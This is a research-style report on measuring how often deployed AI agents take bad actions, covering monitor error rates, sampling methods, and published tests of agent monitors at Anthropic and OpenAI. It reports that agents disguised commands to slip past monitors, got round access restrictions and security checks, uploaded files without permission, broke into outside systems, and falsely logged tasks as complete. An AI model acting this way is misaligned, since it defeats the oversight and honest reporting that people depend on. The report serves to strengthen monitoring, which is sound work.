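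Programs can apply the mechanical rules and state checks to every run, for example by searching for refunds without approval. A monitor then screens the runs that these checks did not settle. Its verdict depends on what it can read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from this model so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision, and hides the tools' replies because they may contain planted instructions. The model therefore cannot distinguish an identification number the agent looked up from one it made up. With the same restrictions, the shop's monitor could not detect the wrong digit in the refund.

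People then judge a sample of runs, including some that the monitor did not flag. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. However, this guidance is for tests of models' capabilities and leaves agents to other documents.

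Reviewing only runs that were marked the same way biases the result. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed runs that an automatic check had marked as failures and raised the best agent's score from 51 to 63 of 165 tasks. They did not review the runs marked as successes, so their corrections could only raise the score. If the shop read only flagged runs, its corrections could only lower the number of bad runs.

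Reviewers also need to agree on which evidence takes priority. Gan and colleagues ranked the state of the affected system above screenshots and the results of actions, and ranked those above anything the agent wrote. Dubois and colleagues add that reviewers should ideally not know what the monitor decided.

### Agreement between reviewers

Two people should judge some of the runs independently, to test whether the rules are clear enough. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when bad runs are rare. If only one run in 2,000 is bad, two reviewers who approve everything will agree every time and both miss the bad run.

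Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people review 80 test conversations with an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. They agreed on whether there was a defect in 90% of the conversations, but chance would have given about 74.2%:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) = 0.61

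On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect, so a single reviewer would probably have undercounted the defects.

Agreement can also look high because the test is lenient. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their model's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale. A rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

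### Why most flagged runs are acceptable

Suppose 500 of the shop's million runs are bad, a prevalence of 0.05%. The monitor has a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. Anthropic measured the same rates for its model, though it counted single actions rather than runs.

| | Bad runs | Acceptable runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 415 | 3,998 | 4,413 |
| Not flagged | 85 | 995,502 | 995,587 |
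| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 415 of the 4,413 flagged runs are bad, so precision is about 9%. The monitor wrongly flags a very small share of acceptable runs, but there are 1,999 acceptable runs for every bad one. If the shop reported the flagged share, 0.44%, as its rate of bad runs, that figure would be almost nine times the true rate.

A formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978 can correct for this, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that judge text. The flagged runs consist of the bad runs that the monitor catches and the acceptable ones that it flags by mistake:

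flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the shop, this is (0.4413% − 0.4%) / (83% − 0.4%) = 0.05%, which is correct.

Now suppose the shop assumes a false positive rate of 0.45%. The numerator becomes 0.4413% − 0.45%, and the estimate is about −0.01%, or −105 bad runs. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false positive rate.

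An error of this size is easy to make. Anthropic measured its 0.4% rate on 10,000 tool calls, or about 40 false alarms. Sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29% to 0.54%. To measure the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the shop would need people to judge about 1.5 million acceptable runs, more than its agent completed all year.

Pinterest has the same difficulty when it estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the company's method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of all detections wrong. Pinterest therefore adjusts its model mainly to reduce false positives.

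The correction works much better when bad cases are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a scanner to look for security weaknesses in add-on instructions for agents. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the instructions, and the correction raised this only to 26.5%, even though the scanner wrongly flagged about 6% of those without weaknesses.

A poor monitor can make the formula useless at any prevalence. If recall is barely higher than the false positive rate, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. The formula also can't correct the results of a monitor that flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that the coffee agent's automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects.

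The shop can avoid relying on the false positive rate if people read all 4,413 flagged runs. They should find the 415 bad ones, and dividing that number by the recall gives an estimate of 415 / 0.83 = 500 bad runs in total. This estimate depends only on the recall, which is also uncertain. Anthropic's 83% comes from 52 dangerous actions, so the true recall could plausibly be from 70% to 91%, which would mean between 460 and 590 bad runs. Recall also varies with the kind of bad action, so the shop would have to measure it on its own runs.

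### The bad runs that nobody flagged

To measure recall, the shop needs to know how many bad runs the monitor missed. In the example, it missed 85 among 995,587 unflagged runs, or about one in 11,700. At five minutes per run, reviewers would need more than 800 hours to read 10,000 unflagged runs chosen at random. They would find 0.85 bad runs on average, with a 43% chance of finding none.

Reviewers may find no bad runs in a sample even though some exist. If a share p of all runs is bad, the chance that n random runs include no bad ones is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Reviewers who find no bad runs in n can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

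With 10,000 runs, the limit is 0.03%, or up to 299 missed bad runs. The shop could then report that at least 415 runs were bad, and probably no more than 714. If the reviewers found one bad run instead of none, they would estimate about 100 missed bad runs and 515 bad runs in total, with a 95% range of 416 to about 970.

The shop would have read 14,413 runs to get this result. If it had read that many at random, without a monitor, it would have found about seven bad runs, which is consistent with a total between 200 and 1,000. In this example, the monitor greatly raises the estimate's minimum but hardly lowers its maximum. To lower the maximum, people would have to read more of the unflagged runs or choose them better.

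### Reading more where the risk is higher

In stratified sampling, auditors divide the runs into groups, sample each group separately and weight the results by group size. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged runs involve a refund, and these contain 60 of the 85 missed runs. If reviewers read 5,000 runs with refunds and 5,000 without, they will find about 15 bad runs, instead of the one they would find in a simple random sample of the same size. They read a quarter of the refund group, so if they find 15 bad runs there, they estimate 60 in the whole group.

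Stratification improves precision less than it increases findings. The typical error in the estimated number of missed runs falls only from about 92 to 71, because the other 25 bad runs are scattered among 975,587 ordinary ones. If the refund group contained 80 of the 85 bad runs, the typical error would fall to about 35. Stratification can also leave many bad runs undetected if the auditors misjudge where the risk lies. Even if they found no bad runs in a sample of 5,000 runs without refunds, that group could still contain up to 585.

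Pinterest gives items with more views and higher risk scores a greater chance of entering the sample, but counts each one for less in the result, so an item with ten times the chance of selection gets a tenth of the weight. Every item has some chance of selection, and the risk score is never used to decide whether an item breaks the rules. Dobi and colleagues say that an outdated score therefore tends to make the estimate less precise rather than biased.

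*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a combination of groups and risk-based selection on six datasets, none of which involved agents. For a program that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, the combination estimated the error rate with about a ninth of the average squared error of random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, risk-based selection alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, but adding groups made it better than random. On a second set of digits, risk-based selection worked better without the groups.

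### A range that includes the monitor's mistakes

The range that auditors report often covers only sampling error. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, with a 95% range from 0.045% to 0.052%. The range is narrow because the sample was large, but it does not account for mistakes by the models that sorted the conversations, including the first screening step, which missed about 10% of the relevant ones.

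*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include both kinds of uncertainty in a study of reviews of 82 scientific papers. The researchers repeated their calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers at random and varying the model's error rates within the limits their checks had shown. The spread of the results gave the range.

They redrew whole papers because reviews of the same paper tend to resemble each other. The shop would redraw customers, since one customer's unusual account could cause dozens of similar bad runs. The method assumes that the monitor makes mistakes equally often on every kind of case. If it misses bad refunds more often than bad address changes, the shop should calculate the two rates separately.

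### Actions, runs and users

The same events can produce very different rates. Suppose the shop's million runs come from 100,000 customers, each run contains 50 actions, and each bad run contains one bad action.

| Unit | Bad | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 500 | 50,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Runs | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| Customers, if each bad run involves a different one | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
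| Customers, if all the bad runs involve the same 50 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |

A company that wanted to look safe could report the rate per action, while a critic could report the rate per customer, and both figures would be correct. None of these rates measures how many people were harmed, because the stranger who received the refund was not the customer in that run. Pinterest counts views because a harmful post matters more if a million people see it than if nobody does. For a similar reason, the shop might also report how much money its agent misdirected.

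The monitor's error rates have to use the same unit as the result. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable actions, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one action in 18% of acceptable runs with 50 actions (1 − 0.996^50). The shop would have about 180,000 false alarms instead of the 3,998 it would have if 0.4% were the rate per run. Zhang and colleagues declined to combine their results into one recall figure because one batch counted recurring problems and another counted individual defects.

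An overall rate also depends on what people use the system for. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for harm to users' beliefs, judgments or actions in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. If more people started asking for relationship advice, the overall rate would rise even if Claude behaved as before. A company that compares its rates from year to year therefore also needs to report them by type of task.

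### What makes an audit independent

NIST's definition of an audit allows an organisation to audit itself, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, does not count a company's internal audit team as independent. Under the proposal, auditors would have no direct financial stake in the company, and their pay would not depend on the result. They would keep auditing separate from consulting, disclose any ties to the company, and wait before moving between the company and the audit firm.

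An auditor on fixed pay still has a reason to please the client if they hope to be hired again. The proposal therefore says that audit firms should not rely on one client for much of their income, and that payment arrangements should preferably not make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. Because many people with the necessary expertise own shares in AI companies, the proposal would bar only lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit, and let others on the team own them if they disclose it.

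The measured rate also depends on who chooses the runs. If the shop picked 10,000 runs for an outside auditor, it could leave out the embarrassing ones, and no formula could correct for that. The auditor should draw the sample from the full list and check that list against an outside record, such as the card company's refunds. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors randomly sample logs to detect selective disclosure, and that they draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

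The auditor's tools can also introduce bias. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. An outside auditor who screens the shop's runs with the same model that powers its agent may therefore miss some of the agent's mistakes. The auditor should at least compare the results with a different model's.

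## Tests of how well people and models find bad actions in logs

An estimated rate of bad runs depends on the recall and false positive rate of the person or model reading the logs. Researchers can measure these only on runs whose faults somebody has already identified, and several teams have done so for both people and language models. In many tests, the fault is a failed task rather than a harmful action. None of the results cover agents that try to evade detection.

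### Human reading and automatic scores

WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks on copies of websites, including shops and a discussion forum. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on each task in four set-ups, for a total of 660 runs. An automatic scorer marked 468 runs as failures. People then read the 468 runs and found that 47 (10%) had succeeded.

The scorer often rejected a correct answer because of its format, or missed a change the agent had made. In one run, the agent worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes but gave its final command in an invalid format, so the run counted as a failure.

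Nobody read the 192 runs marked as successes, which could include some that did damage along the way.

The readers also classified the 102 runs that had really failed in the best set-up. In 32 of them, the agent had scrolled up and down without learning anything new, and in 13 it had answered before it had the evidence. In seven, the agent had recorded the task as 100% complete in its notes.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to read logs on a larger scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and searched the logs from four of the benchmarks with Docent, using GPT-5 as the judge. The logs revealed several things that the scores did not:

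- In a flight-booking test, agents charged the wrong payment card. One user had a budget of $1,000, and the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method.
- In eight cases, a web agent came across the published answers to its own test.
- The standard harness for the flight-booking test contained real test questions as examples, so the researchers discarded its scores.
- On a web research benchmark, the judge flagged a violated instruction in 45% of the successful runs, for example because the agent had not found evidence for everything in its answer.

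People checked some of the runs that a judge had flagged in three benchmarks, and upheld 87% of 49 runs, all of 31 and 94% of 36. With only 31 runs checked, the true precision could be as low as about 90% even on the benchmark where they upheld every flag. The checks did not measure recall, the share of all bad actions that the judge caught, because missed actions are much harder to find in long, complicated logs.

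In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both precision and recall, but on a narrower question. They gave language models failed runs from the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, along with the airline's policy and the answer key, and asked them whether the agent or the test was at fault. The researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. GPT-5 found 92% of these with 66% precision, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96% with 73% precision.

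The researchers saw the models' answers before making their final checks, which may have raised the apparent recall. However, a team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same tasks and listed 24 as faulty. Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 and GPT-5 flagged 22, so the high recall does not depend on one team's labels. The models also had the answer key, which nobody has for a real customer's request.

### Evidence before, during and after a run

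Ideally, an organisation would catch a bad action before it happens. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what rules, statistical methods and language models can find at three points: before a run, when only the agent's task and permissions are available; during the run, when the log is incomplete; and afterwards.

Before a run, the methods had to find unneeded permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. The F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Flagging every permission gave an F1 of 0.60, and the best language model scored 0.70.

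Some of the better results came from a flaw in the data. In one of the six sources, the permission the agent needed was always listed first. A rule that flagged every permission after the first caught all 510 unnecessary ones and no needed ones, without using any information about what the permissions allowed.

The methods had to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, both during a run and after it. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing scores 50%. On 376 coding runs, a method that used the run's length and the links between its steps scored 74% after a quarter of the run and 80% at the end. On 660 customer service runs, no method scored above 67%, even with the complete log.

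The early result for coding is less useful than it looks. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter, and a model that used only the size of the run scored 79% at the same point. A monitor also can't identify the quarter point of a run until the run is over.

The tests before and after a run used different data and measured different things, so they can't show how much an organisation loses by waiting. The coding result is a fairer comparison because the method and runs were the same throughout. But it concerns failed tasks, and a harmful run can succeed at its task.

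### Finding the step that went wrong

An auditor who knows that a run failed still has to find where it went wrong. In a 2025 benchmark called Who&When, people read 184 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents, and marked the decisive mistake in each. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive mistake as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

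The mistake can be hard to find because its effects may come much later. In an example from *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a wrong decision at step 7 goes unnoticed until software tests fail. Who&When tested three ways of using a language model to find the step where the mistake happened: giving it the whole log, going through the log one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the section to search. Even the leading models of the time rarely identified the exact step.

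Results have improved, but models still often miss the decisive step. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that follows the dependencies between steps. On Who&When's automatically generated agent teams, the method found the exact step in 46.0% of runs, compared with 38.8% for the best language model on its own. On hand-designed teams, it found the exact step in 29.1% of runs, or up to 53.4% if an answer within five steps counted as correct. It named the right agent in 68% of runs with generated teams and 73% with hand-designed ones, which might be enough to decide which agent's instructions to fix.

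Newer models did little better. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on 126 of the automatically generated runs, GPT-5.5 found the step in 45.2% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it in 45.2% to 50.0% over repeated attempts. Choosing a step at random succeeded in about 12%. The researchers cut each step to 1,500 characters, so the models may not have seen all the evidence.

*TRAIL* (2025) introduced a harder test, in which a model must find every error in a run and name its type. People labelled 841 errors in 148 runs, some of them successful. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) achieved much better results by having a model judge each step separately and then check the whole run.

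| Method | Correct place and type, research tasks | Correct place and type, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log at once | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole log at once | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, each step and then the run | 61.6% | 63.8% |

These percentages are a kind of precision, the share of reported errors that matched a labelled one. The average run contained almost six errors, so a method could score well by reporting one obvious error and missing the rest. Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, which makes evaluation software. Still, the difference between the two GPT-5.4 results is large and suggests that companies should not simply paste a long log into a model and ask what went wrong.

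In one research task, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video but made them up. The step-by-step check found a badly formed tool call and the invented figures. Only the check of the whole run found that the agent had never retrieved relevant evidence and had kept repeating an approach that didn't work.

### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The shop's audit calculation was based on this model's 17% miss rate and 0.4% false positive rate, which are among the few error rates that come from real work.

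Anthropic calls an action overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. It collected 52 such actions from its employees' sessions. In each case, an employee had refused permission or someone had flagged the action afterwards. It also used 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

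The model decides in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it looks at the same information again and reasons before deciding.

| Error | Sample | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

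The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more bad actions. An auditor could instead send everything the first stage flags to human reviewers. That would raise recall to about 93%, but it would also raise the number of false alarms in the 10,000 ordinary calls from 40 to 850.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the model's instructions, but every change made the results worse overall.

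The sample of 52 is small, and it contains only actions that somebody noticed. If the model is worse at detecting the kinds of action that people overlook, its true miss rate is above 17%. The model also doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows automatically, so it can't catch a harmful edit there. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the 10,000 ordinary calls were harmless. Any overeager actions among them would make the false positive rate look higher than it is.

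Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later comparison of auto mode with people. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

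Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were reviewing these requests while doing other work, in a project that wasn't theirs, so an auditor who reads a log carefully would probably do better. The result is still a reason not to treat a user's approval as proof that an action was acceptable.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

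### Rules that nobody stated

An outside test found much higher miss rates. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They labeled the agents' actions using a reference answer for each task that defined what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%).

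Leniency wasn't the checkers' only problem. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The main reason was that the checkers did not know the rules. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved the action. According to the reference answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output.

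The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Misses and false alarms both fell sharply.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the rules | Authorised actions blocked, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

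The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the added rules were complete, so real requests probably fall in between. Auditors need to know the rules for the same reason.

Showing the checker the tools' replies helped only when it also knew the rules. In a separate comparison of nine models, adding the replies raised the overall miss rate from 58% to 62% without the rules but cut it from 9% to 2% with them. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker has to read an earlier reply to learn whose job it is. Anthropic had found that its own model did worse when given the agent's messages and the tools' replies, but had not tested adding missing rules.

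A stronger model did not solve the problem either. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, Claude Code missed one of the 24 out-of-scope actions, but only because the model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, which counts as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. A low miss rate is therefore little evidence that a checker works well unless the false positive rate is also known.

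A checker may approve an action even when it rates that action as poorly authorised. With the rules included, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small.

### Forbidden calls, wrong purposes and omissions

The easiest bad action to find is a tool call that a rule forbids outright. If the shop's agent is never allowed to delete a customer account, a program can search the log for that call and find every recorded case.

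Few written rules are simple enough for a built-in control to enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers write for Claude Code and looked for built-in controls that could enforce them. An automatic classifier found a match for 16.6% of the rules, but only about 35% of its matches agreed with human labels. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which no permission setting inspects. Other rules depend on the meaning of an action or the state of the system.

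A permitted call made for the wrong purpose is harder to detect because it looks normal. The reader has to compare it with what the user wanted, and the tests of permission checkers show how often that comparison fails. The shop's £60 refund is an example if the log shows an approval for a different order.

Omissions leave no suspicious entry in the log. In one WebArena-Lite task, an agent had to produce a sales report for February. It entered the right dates but never ran the report. Every entry was correct, so a reader could find the fault only by working out which step should have come next.

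The evidence may also be in a part of the log that the reader doesn't check. *AgentS4D* (2026) recorded where evidence appeared in 4,461 unsafe test runs. It appeared in the delivered result in 82% of runs but in changes to stored data in only 22%, so checking only the stored data would have missed it in most runs.

None of these studies tested the same reader on forbidden calls, wrong purposes and omissions in the same set of runs, so the size of the difference is unknown. A company that tests its monitor only on forbidden calls will probably overestimate the monitor's recall.

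### Disagreement between labellers

All these accuracy figures depend on labels that may be wrong. The two teams that reviewed τ-bench's airline tasks agreed on 41 of 50, a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Both considered 20 tasks faulty and 21 sound. Only Kirgis and colleagues considered another five faulty, and only Amazon's team considered the remaining four faulty. In one disputed task, the answer key required the agent to cancel a booking that, according to Kirgis and colleagues, met none of the airline's conditions for cancellation.

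Sonnet 4.5 agreed with one team on 40 tasks and with the other on 41, about as often as the teams agreed with each other. It flagged 33 tasks, while the teams flagged 25 and 24, so most of its disagreements were over tasks that it flagged and a team did not.

Models can agree with each other more closely than people do. In one check by Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with a kappa of 0.82. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since models from different companies may make the same mistakes. A model's judgments can also vary between runs. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

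A single label can be too strict when several answers are reasonable. If two mistakes together caused a failure and the label names the first, a model that names the second counts as wrong, even though fixing either mistake might have prevented the failure. Some of the missed steps in Who&When may be disagreements of this kind.

Reviewers can disagree about individual cases and still arrive at similar overall rates. The two airline teams disagreed about nine tasks, but their differences almost cancelled out, so one team found 50% of all the tasks faulty and the other 48%. Such disagreement is acceptable when an organisation wants to estimate how often its agents misbehave, but not when it has to decide whether a particular employee or supplier was to blame.

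## What monitoring of deployed agents has found

Some companies now monitor the agents that their employees and customers use, and outside researchers have studied sessions that developers chose to publish. These studies cover real work, which most tests of monitors do not. However, they mostly count alerts, approvals or complaints rather than bad runs, and few estimate how much they missed.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

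In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. A language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything an agent saw and did, including its tool calls and chain of thought. The more serious cases go to a person for review within 30 minutes, which may limit the damage but is usually too late to stop the action.

OpenAI's monitor had checked tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, but none at the highest level. According to a news report, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, even the most common behaviours each made up under 1% of traffic, which could still mean up to 200,000 runs in every 20 million.

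Some agents disguised commands to get them past a monitor, or used other copies of the model to get around a restriction. Others tried to upload files to the public internet. In one run, after receiving hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, an agent began replying with harmful commands and telling the sender to ignore its rules. OpenAI thought this looked more like confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation, but some readers thought the agent was trying to make the messages stop.

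OpenAI found no sabotage and no scheming, which is an agent's hidden pursuit of its own goals. It thought the agents were mostly too eager to complete their assigned tasks.

About 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of runs is fewer than one per 10,000 runs. This rate doesn't show how common moderately bad runs are, because the count includes tests and any false alarms and omits any bad runs the monitor missed.

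### Employee reports as a test of the monitor

OpenAI's one check on missed cases was to compare the monitor's flags with the problems that employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged all of those, as well as problems that nobody had reported.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how many problems employees reported. If they had reported 20 and the monitor had caught them all, its recall could still be as low as 86%. That figure assumes the reported problems are typical, but employees probably report the obvious ones, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

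If there were 100 bad runs, 40 obvious and 60 subtle, and the monitor caught all the obvious ones but only six subtle ones, its recall would be 46%. If employees reported only five of the obvious runs, OpenAI could still truthfully say that the monitor had caught everything they reported.

A reader objected that employee reports were a low bar, and asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against deliberate attempts to evade it. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring replied that a model would first have to work out how to evade the monitor, and that its chain of thought would probably reveal the planning. The researcher added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority.

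The reply makes sense for deliberate evasion, as long as the chain of thought shows what the model is planning. It does not help with mistakes, because an agent that gets a digit of an order number wrong has no plan for the chain of thought to show.

Another reader asked why a model that had begun to scheme would report a copy of itself. The researcher agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI should measure it. For now, the researcher thought it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models, partly because the main problem so far was agents' obsession with completing the task or seeming to. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, read each run. This is a useful precaution, but a model from a different company would be a more independent check.

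### Runs outside the monitor's coverage

OpenAI said in March that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from employees' custom or local set-ups. Coverage seems to have been lower for agents that employees ran outside coding tools.

In October 2026, METR estimated that 99.2% of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). For internal agents that used OpenAI's models through the Responses API, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%. This second estimate covers only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and METR considers it very uncertain.

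A small gap in coverage can contain many of the bad runs. If a monitor covered 85% of runs, and the rate of bad runs were five times as high in the other 15%, about 47% of all bad runs would go unmonitored. Unusual set-ups may well be riskier than standard ones, since they may lack the standard controls.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected this. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks, so better monitoring coverage might not have been enough.

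### A monitor that follows the whole run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions said to submit them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then submitted the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea and used it in their own entries.

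In another case, a security check blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem. The model then disguised its next attempt to get round the check, and said so openly to the user and in its chain of thought. This fits the researcher's prediction that the chain of thought would reveal evasion, although OpenAI would have had more trouble finding a case in which the model did not mention its evasion.

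OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to follow the whole run, because each step can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something nobody would approve. Its new monitor follows the whole run while the agent works, and can pause the run and alert the user.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the agent had permission to stop, but it timed out before it could run. Its low severity rating seems to reflect that lucky timeout more than the action itself.

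OpenAI does not report how many cases it replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed. The model also does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay. Above all, the test used problems OpenAI already knew about, so it can't show how well the monitor detects new ones.

OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks. It has also been tuning the system to interrupt users less often. OpenAI says this does not weaken the safeguards, but in Anthropic's test of auto mode, the step that removed most false alarms also let more bad actions through.

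### Nearly a million tool calls to Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) asked a different question. Instead of looking for bad actions, it estimated how much harm agents' actions could do and how closely people supervised them. It used two sources:

- **Public API:** Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate calls into runs.
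- **Claude Code:** Anthropic could follow these sessions from start to finish, but people use the product overwhelmingly for software work.

Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so Claude rated the risk of each API tool call, using the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. The scale ran from 1, for an action with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for one that could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. For example, retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, and sending meeting reminders scored 1.7.

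About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 0.8% is the share of individual actions that were irreversible, not the share that caused harm. Most of the irreversible actions may be what the user wanted, and a reversible action can still be wrong. If every run had 50 independent tool calls, 33% of runs would contain at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower because some agents send many emails and others send none, but Anthropic could not calculate it without linking the calls into runs.

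Reversibility can also be hard to judge from a single call. Submitting results to a public benchmark might look reversible because the submission can be closed, but OpenAI could not undo other participants' use of the idea.

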